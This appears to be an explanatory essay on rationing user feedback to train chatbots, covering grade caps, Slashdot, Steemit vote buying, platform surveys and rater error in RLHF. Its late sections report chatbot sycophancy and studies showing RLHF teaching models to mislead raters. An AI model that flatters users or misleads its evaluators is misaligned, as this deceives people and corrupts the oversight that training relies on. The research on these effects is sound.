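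A chatbot can't complain or lose work, so this explanation applies better to a social feed where authors see their likes. But raters can be generous to chatbots too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 4,000 human ratings of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, about 80% of the answers scored above 4, and a large share of them got a 7. GPT-3.5, judging the same answers, gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. The researchers took the high human scores as a sign that the answers were good. Even if they were, when so many answers get the top score, the ratings can't be used to tell the excellent ones from the rest.

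From autumn 2027, Harvard will limit the number of A grades in a course to 20% of its undergraduates plus four. *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (Harvard FAS, 2026) quotes a supporter's argument that informal appeals for stricter grading have "small, temporary, and uneven effects", whereas a cap binds everyone equally. A professor who grades strictly on her own harms only her own students, much as an employer who gives an honest three-star rating harms only one freelancer.

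WBUR's *Harvard faculty votes to limit A's in undergrad courses* (2026) explains that the rule allows four extra A's because a fixed share works badly in small classes. In a seminar of five, a plain 20% cap would allow only one A, even if three students had done outstanding work. With the extra four, all five can get one. A class of ten can have six A's, and a lecture course of 500 can have 104, just under 21%. A developer who capped top marks in small batches would face the same choice between a rule that forces false reports and one that hardly limits anyone.

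Harvard's cap on A grades also leaves A-minuses unlimited, so professors can still give one to everyone else. If only the top mark were scarce, raters could likewise give every flattering answer the next mark down. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* says that the university will reassess the policy after three years, so its results won't be known for some time.

Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) ran an experiment in which supervisors rated workers, whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to spread out their ratings, though the effect was less clear among people who had already worked under unrestricted ratings. The higher output doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. A chatbot doesn't work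 for a bonus, so its developer would benefit only from more accurate ratings.

### A scale without a zero

Like quadratic credits, all these methods compare items within a set, so they may not show whether a rater is happy with most of the answers or thinks they are all poor. A stricter rater might think the four answers are worth 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 0.25 out of 10. She would still divide her 100 points into 40, 30, 25 and 5, as the more generous rater did. Her ranking and her best and worst choices would also be the same, as would her top mark if the rules required one.

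Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show how one person's traits or preferences compare with each other, but not how that person compares with anyone else. Best-worst scaling reduces the problem by mixing items across many sets, which places a whole collection on one scale. But some items will still rank near the top even if everything in the collection is bad.

The property that causes this problem also seems to protect against faking. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, compared forced-choice and ordinary tests across 49 samples. Tests with more purely relative scores resisted faking better but measured their intended traits less well. Balancing the desirability of the statements, which makes a test harder to fake, also tended to make its scores more relative.

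A budget can keep some information about overall quality if it sets a maximum and lets people leave votes unused. A user who gives none of her five thumbs-up in a week of poor answers gives the developer a sign of their poor quality that a compulsory ranking would hide. She can't show that a week was exceptionally good in the same way, because she can't give more than five.

Reward models trained on pairs of answers also lack information about overall quality. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the better of two bad answers counts as a winner like any other. *AIR* (2025) shows that overall quality can matter in training. Its experiments used direct preference optimisation on pairs with similar gaps in quality but different overall levels. Models trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across the benchmarks than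 models trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. The researchers could not have told those pairs apart using data that recorded only which answer won.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving raters the option of rejecting every answer. The reward for an answer is then

R = log(share of raters who choose it) − log(share who reject them all)

which is above zero if more people choose the answer than reject the whole set. If 40 raters in 100 chose the correction, 32 the praise, 6 the generic advice and 2 the rambling reply, while 20 rejected everything, the rewards would be about 0.69, 0.47, −1.20 and −2.30. The scale now has a meaningful zero. In an experiment based on film reviews, a system that used it to withhold unacceptable answers let through 70% fewer of them than ordinary best-of-N selection did.

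A "none of these" button would be easy to add to a feedback budget, but it records what raters find acceptable, and in this example they accept the praise.

### What a budget adds to a pairwise comparison

The usual way of collecting preference data already forces raters to choose between responses. A rater who sees a response that corrects the user next to one that praises the user can't approve of both, so a feedback budget can't add that trade-off.

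Making people choose between answers may help by itself. Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers individually and also compare them in pairs. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. In some of the cases they examined, people had rated the answer with more content higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side. A company that relies on thumbs-up might therefore reduce some bias just by showing users two answers and asking them to choose.

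It is harder to say which method trains a better chatbot. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to supply ratings and comparisons, trained a reward model on each, and used each model to select answers. The model that did better was the one trained on the kind of feedback people used to judge the results. When people compared answers, the model trained on comparisons improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated answers, the model trained on comparisons improved on it by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

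Forced choice also leaves a lot of flattery in the data. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between two answers, yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

A budget adds a trade-off between prompts. Suppose a rater sees ten pairs, each containing a flattering answer and a correction. In seven she slightly prefers the flattery, by 1 point, and in three, where the mistake is serious, she prefers the correction by 4. Under ordinary comparisons, flattery wins seven to three. With 100 quadratic credits to spend across the ten pairs, she would put about 1.3 votes on each flattering answer she prefers and 5.4 on each correction she prefers, so the corrections would lead by about 16 votes to 9. The budget changes how much each choice counts without changing which answer she chooses in any pair.

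Thumbs-up data don't compare answers to the same prompt, because the user normally sees only one. If she has five thumbs-up a week, she can weigh praise for her business plan against help with her tax return or a recipe she liked, but not against an honest answer about the plan, which she didn't see. A budget can make her withhold a vote from the praise, but the developer can't learn from this that she would have preferred the honest answer.

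Comparisons between prompts can still be useful for training. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of answers to different prompts. These models selected better answers than models trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. The researchers calculated that doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%.

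But the labels in those experiments came from existing reward models, with random errors added. Those models could score a poem and an answer about a lease on the same scale. A person might find the comparison baffling, or might judge the questions instead of the answers. If she had credits to divide between a limerick and advice about chest pain, she would probably put most of them on the medical advice because it matters more, even if the advice was mediocre and the limerick was perfect.

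## Platforms that ration votes and signals

A few platforms limit the votes or signals people can use day to day, and leave them to decide whether to use them and on what. Records from these platforms show problems that a survey with a feedback budget doesn't, such as votes that are cast too late, go to the wrong place or are put up for sale.

### Slashdot's expiring points

Slashdot is a technology news site whose readers discuss each story, often in hundreds of comments. In 2003 every comment had a score from −1 to +5, and most started at 1. The site chose moderators from users with a good record and gave each five points to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one, and the moderator attached a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". The site tied the supply of points to the number of comments, so the comments could not all reach +5. It also showed samples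 of these decisions to other users, who marked each one as fair or unfair.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of logs covering about 490,000 comments and 294,000 moderation decisions by 24,069 people. Reviewers agreed with the moderator 92% of the time overall, and with 94% of decisions to raise a score but only 77% of decisions to lower one. Fewer than one comment in ten finished with a 4 or 5, so the top scores didn't become the norm as five-star ratings did for freelancers.

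The agreement figures are high partly because the reviewers saw the moderator's decision before judging it. Calling someone else's decision fair is also easier than reaching the same decision independently. Besides limiting moderators' points, Slashdot chose moderators for their record and had others check their work. Without a comparison group that had unlimited points, the study can't show how much the limit contributed.

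The system was slow. Half of the comments that received any points took more than 83 minutes to receive the first one. A typical discussion was half over after 174 minutes, and more than 40% of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to do so. Part of the delay was deliberate, because a comment needed points from two to five people to reach +4 so that no single moderator could decide its score.

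Moderators also left many mistakes uncorrected. Of the decisions that at least two thirds of reviewers called unfair, other moderators reversed only 34% of those that had raised a score and 40% of those that had lowered one.

Late comments received much less attention. Moderators gave points to 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% of those in the last fifth. Late comments may have been worse, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the late comments that received a point waited a median of 288 minutes for it, compared with 22 minutes for early ones. Moderators could also hide low-scoring comments, and were less likely to reverse an unfair decision that had left a comment with a low score.

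The lack of a vote could mean that moderators agreed with a comment's score or that they never saw the comment. Lampe and Resnick suggest showing neglected comments to more moderators, and treating a lack of votes as agreement with the score only after enough moderators have seen the comment. A chatbot developer could similarly record which answers users read while they still had votes left.

A Slashdot moderator's role is closer to a rater's than to a chatbot user's, because she sorts comments for other readers and most of the comments aren't addressed to her. Her decisions show that people can use scarce points in a way their community considers fair, but they give little evidence of how she would rate a chatbot's praise of her own business plan.

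### Steemit's recharging votes

Steemit is a social network that pays its users in cryptocurrency. Authors earn money when people vote for their posts, and voters earn money by voting for posts that others later vote for. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, a 2019 analysis of more than 539 million actions recorded on the site, reports that Steemit had issued over $40 million in rewards by the end of August 2018.

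Each vote uses some of a person's voting power. Suppose a vote uses 2% of a voter's remaining power and counts in proportion to her power when she casts it, and she regains 20 percentage points a day, up to 100%. If she casts ten votes in one sitting each day, her power falls from 100% to about 82% and recovers by the next day. If she casts 40, she soon starts each day with about 36%, and her votes average a quarter of their full weight. Her total influence is about the same in both cases, equal to nine or ten full votes a day.

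This rule avoids some of the problems with a weekly allowance. A heavy user never runs out completely, and she has no deadline for using up her votes. But her power can't rise above 100%, so she gives up nothing by voting when it is at that level, as with a capped token balance.

Steemit also gives more weight to the votes of people who hold more of its currency. *A Puff of Steem* explains that this can make fake accounts useless, because dividing the same coins among a hundred accounts doesn't increase their total influence. The drawback is that richer users have more say. Independent Australia's *Social media platform mirrors real world economics* describes how large holders could ruin the reputations of small ones by voting against them.

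The payments also gave people a reason to vote for posts they didn't value. Suppose a user's vote adds $2 to an author's earnings and earns her 50 cents. If the author offers her another $1 for the vote, both gain, whatever she thinks of the post. She could earn more by voting for a post of her own. Steemit users did vote for themselves, and some formed rings to vote for each other. Mishra found evidence in the site's transaction records that authors bought votes (*Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*). According to Independent Australia, anyone with enough money could reach the top of the trending page regardless of the quality of their work.

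Rationing didn't prevent vote buying, and it may have helped to create the market, since unlimited votes are hardly worth buying. In August 2019 Steemit gave users a separate allowance of downvotes, so they could oppose posts with bought upvotes without using up their ordinary votes. Upvotes by bots fell afterwards. A feedback budget could likewise count thumbs-down separately from thumbs-up, so that reporting a wrong answer doesn't use up a vote for a good one.

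The theoretical collusion described earlier is therefore a practical danger on social feeds. Authors might pay for one of a reader's five weekly likes, especially if scarcity made each like count for more in the ranking.

Some platforms already limit the influence of individual users without giving them a budget. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that people sometimes block or report posts to make others less likely to see them, and that some platforms respond by capping or rescaling these signals. A hidden cap of this kind limits manipulation, but it can't make users think harder about their choices, because they don't know it exists.

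### Roses and job signals

Votes on Slashdot and Steemit affect what everyone sees. On dating sites and in job markets, people have a limited number of signals and send each one to a particular person or employer, who has to decide whether the sender's interest is serious.

In *Propose with a rose?*, Lee and Niederle (2014) tested a rationed signal at two online dating events in South Korea with 613 participants. For five days, each participant could send up to ten proposals and attach a "virtual rose" to some of them as a sign of special interest. Most people had two roses, but a randomly chosen 20% had eight, and the company didn't announce the difference. The roses were free and had no value except as a signal. Recipients then had four days to accept up to ten proposals.

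A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%, after adjustment for differences between the people who sent and received the proposals. In the unadjusted data, women accepted 12.9% of proposals with a rose and 12.3% of those without. The random allocation of roses gives further support, since 33% of women with eight roses had at least one proposal accepted, compared with 22% of women with two.

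Roses had no effect on the participants the company's index ranked as most desirable, who could already assume that people who wrote to them were interested. Roses worked best when the sender was more desirable than the recipient, who might otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. In those cases, they raised acceptance by more than 50%. Roses don't seem to have worked simply by making proposals easier to notice, a possibility Lee and Niederle also considered. If they had, they should have helped most with the recipients who had the most proposals to read, but those were the same people on whom roses had no effect.

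Since 2006, the American Economic Association has similarly let each academic job candidate signal special interest to two employers. Departments get more suitable applicants than they can interview, and may pass over a strong one because they expect her to go elsewhere.

The limit makes such a signal informative. Suppose a department has 100 applicants, of whom 10 are seriously interested and 90 applied just in case. If signals were unlimited, all 100 might send one, and the department would learn nothing from them. If each applicant can send only two signals, perhaps 5 of the serious applicants and 2 of the others send one to this department. About 71% of the applicants who signal are then serious, compared with 10% of all applicants.

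The evidence on real job candidates is weaker than the evidence on roses. Coles and colleagues (2010) found that signals increased the chance of an interview, but Lee and Niederle point out that the data came from a few candidates who had chosen to answer a survey. Coles and colleagues also lacked important information, such as where else the candidates had applied. According to advice from the American Economic Association, signals seemed to help when candidates sent them to departments ranked similarly to, or lower than, those that had offered them interviews without a signal.

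Many people didn't use their signals well. In the dating experiment, 32% of men and 69% of women sent proposals without a rose while they still had roses. About 30% of all roses went to the most desirable group, where they had no effect. Only 66% of the job candidates surveyed in 2008 said they used the signalling system. Candidates from departments ranked 151st to 480th sent a quarter of their signals to the top 50. They were new to the rules, as most users of a feedback budget would be, and might have improved with practice.

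A signal can be informative even if the preference behind it is unwise. A rose shows that the sender likes the recipient's profile more than most others, but not whether the two would be happy together. The experiment measured accepted proposals and didn't follow what happened on the dates. Lee and Niederle say they can't assess whether the roses made people better off.

In dating and hiring, the recipient mainly needs to know how interested the sender is, and a scarce signal shows this. A chatbot developer also needs to know whether an answer deserves the user's approval, which she can't learn from a thumbs-up, even a scarce one.

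A signal may not show what the sender likes best. The association advises candidates to send their two signals to departments they like that would probably interview them with a signal but not without one, rather than simply to their two favourites. A candidate who follows this advice may not signal her first choice because it is certain to interview her anyway. Similarly, readers who save their likes for posts that aren't yet popular may not like their favourite post.

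### Asking instead of rationing

Platforms can also leave likes unlimited and collect better feedback by occasionally asking users a question. A platform might ask one reader in several hundred whether the post they just saw was worth their time. Pinterest found that showing only engaging content tends to promote low-quality clickbait, and decided to train its recommendations on survey answers too.

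Cunningham and colleagues report that, at the workshop mentioned earlier, experts from five of the seven platforms said their platforms were already surveying users about individual posts. The platforms can't ask everyone about every post, so they train a model on the answers they have to predict how other users would answer about other posts. They then use these predictions as one of the signals in the ranking. The predictions can be quite inaccurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model explained only about 4% of the variation.

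Weak predictions can still improve a ranking that covers millions of posts. In 2020 Facebook factored predicted answers to a "worth your time" question into its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Unlike a budget, a survey lets the platform say what kind of judgement it wants. A like could mean that a post was funny, that its author is a friend or that the reader agrees with it. In a survey, the platform can ask specifically whether the post was informative or misleading. But the wording makes a large difference. Several workshop participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?"

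Surveys also don't limit how many high ratings a person can give, so answers can cluster at the top of the scale, as other ratings do. Participants said it was hard to get anything except a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded by changing the labels rather than limiting top marks. One of its surveys used the labels "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which left more room to distinguish a decent video from a great one.

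According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision it already wanted to make. A vote budget gives a company less room to do this, although the company would still decide how many votes people receive and how much they count.

### Results from 2026

In January 2026 Meta described a survey it had added to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) explains that the platform asks randomly selected viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", offering five possible answers. A model learns to predict their responses.

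Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports Meta's figures for how well different methods identify videos people want. Precision, the share of selected videos that were a good match, was 48.3% for the older signals and 63.2% for the survey model. If Meta judged a good match by people's answers to the same survey question, the survey model had an advantage because it was trained on such answers. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta also says the change increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

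These results support asking people directly, but they don't show that the answers reflect considered preferences. A viewer who can't resist celebrity gossip may truthfully say that another gossip video matches her interests. *Retentive Relevance*, from a Meta team led by Bakhshi and Nguyen, proposes asking people whether they intend to return instead. That question is more forward-looking than a like, but a person who enjoys a chatbot's praise may fully intend to come back for more.

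Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, published a field test in the same month, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The platform placed a small question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", at the bottom of the player, and viewers could answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap. The question appeared on about 0.5% of video views, and people responded less than 2% of the time, so the platform received fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

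There were so few survey answers that clicks and watch time would have outweighed them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore used a separate set of parameters to learn from the survey. They let the main ranking model use what those parameters had learned, but stopped the much larger behavioural dataset from overwriting them. They then added a training step, adapted from direct preference optimisation, that moved the main model towards videos people had said they were satisfied with. A developer with a small number of budgeted votes would face the same problem if she also trained on millions of unrationed likes.

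The researchers compared the new system with the existing ranking for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. A measure of how often people returned over seven days rose by about 0.04%. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, so this small increase is useful evidence.

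But the test doesn't show what happens when satisfaction and engagement conflict, because both went up. Li and colleagues also designed the question to capture people's immediate experience, and asked it while people were still watching. Their answers might help filter out a video with a misleading title, since viewers would already know it had disappointed them. They are less likely to catch pleasant but worthless videos, or flattery, which people may regret only later.

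Seven days is also short for judging effects on clickbait, because even a month-long test can favour it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. The measures against clickbait and pages full of adverts had the largest effect. Users in this group were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years.

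### Who chooses what to judge

A platform that surveys users at random moments controls who is asked and about what, while a feedback budget leaves both choices to users. Suppose a user receives 100 answers from a chatbot in a week, 80 about cooking and 20 about her finances. If the chatbot asks her about five at random, about four will concern cooking. If it gives her five thumbs-up instead, she might use them all on the answers about her finances, and the developer would learn nothing about the cooking answers. The random survey better measures what she thinks of the answers overall, but the votes show which ones mattered most to her.

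Random selection also helps with the neglect seen on Slashdot, because a platform can survey users about late comments and unpopular posts as often as it likes. It can also include people who would never give feedback unprompted. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small share of users often accounts for most likes and other engagement, and that on most platforms only a few percent of users adjust the controls over what they are shown.

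In practice, the control is incomplete. Kuaishou asked its question only after someone had watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so it missed videos that people quickly swiped away. Meta lists bias in how it samples and delivers surveys as an unsolved problem. People can also ignore the question, which introduces nonresponse bias.

At the end of the week, a developer could combine the two methods by randomly picking ten answers a user had received and asking her to divide five votes among them. The developer would choose which answers she judges, and each vote for one answer would leave her fewer for the others. Slashdot divided the work in a similar way, with moderators choosing where to use scarce points and reviewers judging whatever the site showed them. But if fewer than 2% of Kuaishou's viewers would tap a single button, few chatbot users are likely to reread ten answers.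 A developer would probably have to pay a panel of users to do it.

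## Disagreement and error among the raters who train language models

### How often raters agree

Paid raters could read the answers that users won't go back to, but they also make mistakes and disagree with each other. A feedback budget can help only with errors that would become less common if feedback were scarce.

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test or labelled any of the training data, agreed with each other on 77.3%.

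*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic supervised its crowdworkers lightly, judging them by their writing and largely letting them decide what counted as helpful. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs of answers from the same dataset. They chose the original worker's preferred answer only 56.1% of the time.

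Individual raters may be right more often than these figures suggest. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that two raters independently pick the wrong one with probability e. Then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether raters are careless or have different tastes. If all disagreement comes from mistakes, agreement of 73% means that each rater errs about 16% of the time, 63% means about 25%, and 56% means about 33%. But two raters picked at random would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes and 84% of raters preferred one answer while 16% preferred the other.

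Newer studies often subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for example, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for people tossing coins and 1 for people who always agree. With two equally popular options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It was 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers compared the helpfulness of two answers to each of 50 prompts, with a kappa of 0.48. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot responses, and each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32 on a similar measure. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison,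 but these figures give no sign that raters agree more than they did in 2022.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement considerably. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers were harmful. They and the researchers disagreed over matters such as how a chatbot should discuss gun control, and the researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple. After the researchers revised them, agreement in quality checks rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%, without anyone having to ration votes. However, workers who learn to apply a developer's rules may also repeat the developer's mistakes.

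### Carelessness, close calls and taste

Zhang and colleagues studied pairs where raters had chosen opposite answers, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
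| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| False claims and other errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from differences in taste, not from mistakes in rating. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split over whether they preferred a 356-word answer or a 53-word one.

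The researchers had already removed pairs in which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, so their figures leave out many of the close calls that a feedback budget should discourage. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the raters. If a rater clicked at random on a pair with one long answer and one short one, her vote would look like a preference for long or short answers.

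Showing the same person the same item twice is a better test for carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases had no real preference behind them. Another 32% seemed to reflect preferences that people had formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. About 9% looked like misreadings or other failures to do the task. Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't describe ratings in general.

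Raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, so inattention doesn't explain all of this. The inconsistency also isn't purely random. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

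Raters can also fail to recognise which answer they chose. Wu had people pick the better of two answers, then sometimes showed them the other one, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the substitute, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Participants could no longer see both answers side by side, so the experiment partly tested memory, but it still suggests that many people's preferences between such answers are weak.

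Careful raters sometimes disagree seriously. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes experts who judge chatbot answers differently because they follow different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores would not show which philosophy is right.

### How reward models handle disagreement

Standard reward learning treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative, so an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable can beat one that some people love and others hate. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before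 training, so a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split produce the same label.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separated two answers nearly as sharply when raters disagreed about them as when raters agreed. Even when most raters called a pair of answers a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% for pairs with a clear winner. Training on every rater's label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%.

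Nie and colleagues tested whether discarding disputed pairs helps, using Meta's role-playing chatbots. Three annotators independently judged which response was more engaging in each of a set of pairs taken from user conversations. The researchers built three training sets from these labels. The first kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second kept all three labels for every pair, including contradictory ones. The third used every pair once, with one of its three labels chosen at random.

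The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both together and picks the better one. They then tested the models on other pairs, using either one randomly chosen label per pair or only the pairs with unanimous labels.

| Training data | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
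|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels, with conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test, every form of training improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points, and the results for the three training sets were within a point of each other. The noisy labels worked about as well as the clean ones and required far fewer judgements. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, three of them will be unanimous on about 60% of pairs. Collecting three judgements on each of 100 pairs would therefore produce about 60 unanimous pairs, while the same 300 judgements could label 300 different pairs once.

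The single-label test failed to detect most of the improvement. When three annotators split two to one, even a model that always picks the majority's choice will match one of their labels, chosen at random, only two thirds of the time. A developer who tries a feedback budget should therefore have several people judge each test pair, or she may miss a real gain.

Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Requiring unanimous agreement also can't detect a preference for flattery that all three annotators share.

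### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Other researchers have reversed some of the labels in a dataset to measure the damage. Their results seem to conflict. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the preferred answer, but their predictions became much less confident. As explained earlier, random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores without reversing it. When 90 voters in 100 prefer one answer, reversing 30% of the votes cuts the gap from 2.2 to about 0.7.

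Wu measured the gap between reward models' scores for better and worse answers, and found the models less robust to wrong labels than their accuracy suggests. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the gap in a small model, and reversing about 33% halved it in a larger one. In the small model, reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably not notice. The gap matters because the developer trains the chatbot on the scores, not just the ranking. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, training with a smaller gap changes the chatbot's answers less.

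*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested how errors in preference labels affect the trained model. The researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, added errors, and used direct preference optimisation to train a smaller language model to summarise posts and hold conversations. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those it had given before training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each further 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

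Part of the conflict comes from errors already in the data. Gao and colleagues began with labels that were correct by definition, but public datasets contain mistakes before anyone adds more. If 25% of labels are already wrong and a researcher reverses 30% at random, some reversals correct old mistakes and 40% of the labels end up wrong, which is in the range where Gao and colleagues saw performance collapse. Researchers also count noise differently. Randomising half the labels, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* did, should do about as much damage as reversing a quarter of them, because a random label is correct about half the time.

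The results on close calls are harder to reconcile. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest gaps in score or those with the narrowest. Errors on the clear pairs left the reward model largely intact, while errors on the close ones nearly destroyed its signal. This seems to contradict Meta's finding that disputed pairs did little harm, but Wu's close pairs all received reversed labels, which pushed the model consistently in the wrong direction. Raters who were guessing would get about half of them right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the fifth of pairs with the lowest preference strength, by its own measure, made a reward model worse. Reversing the labels on those pairs improved the model, so many of the labels were probably wrong, not just guesses on close pairs.

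Developers can reduce the effect of random errors without changing how people vote. In *ROPO* (2024), reversing 20% of labels lowered the win rate of ordinary direct preference optimisation by 14.4%, but lowered the win rate of a method designed for noisy labels by at most 2.4%. Collecting more comparisons should also help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them wrong, and found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though the trend probably takes more data to appear.

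### Errors that raters share

More labels don't correct errors that most raters make in the same direction. For example, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers look more helpful, and people may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that in one of these studies, by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the answers came from a model told to deceive people. That study is therefore better evidence that people can fall for sycophantic answers than of how often ordinary answers mislead them.

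Raters often have little chance to catch a confident mistake. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, though they could have discovered this by clicking the links.

Preference for length is partly a matter of taste, as the necklace example shows, but random errors can turn it into a bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. The reversals left the labels with no information about quality, yet the model still tended to score longer answers higher. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) also found that wrong labels and irrelevant features did more harm together than separately. A budget that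 removed careless votes might therefore weaken the length bias a little, even if raters' tastes stayed the same.

Wen and colleagues compared the same language models before and after RLHF to test whether the training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They gave 35 recruits three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten computing students ten minutes to judge each program.

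| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
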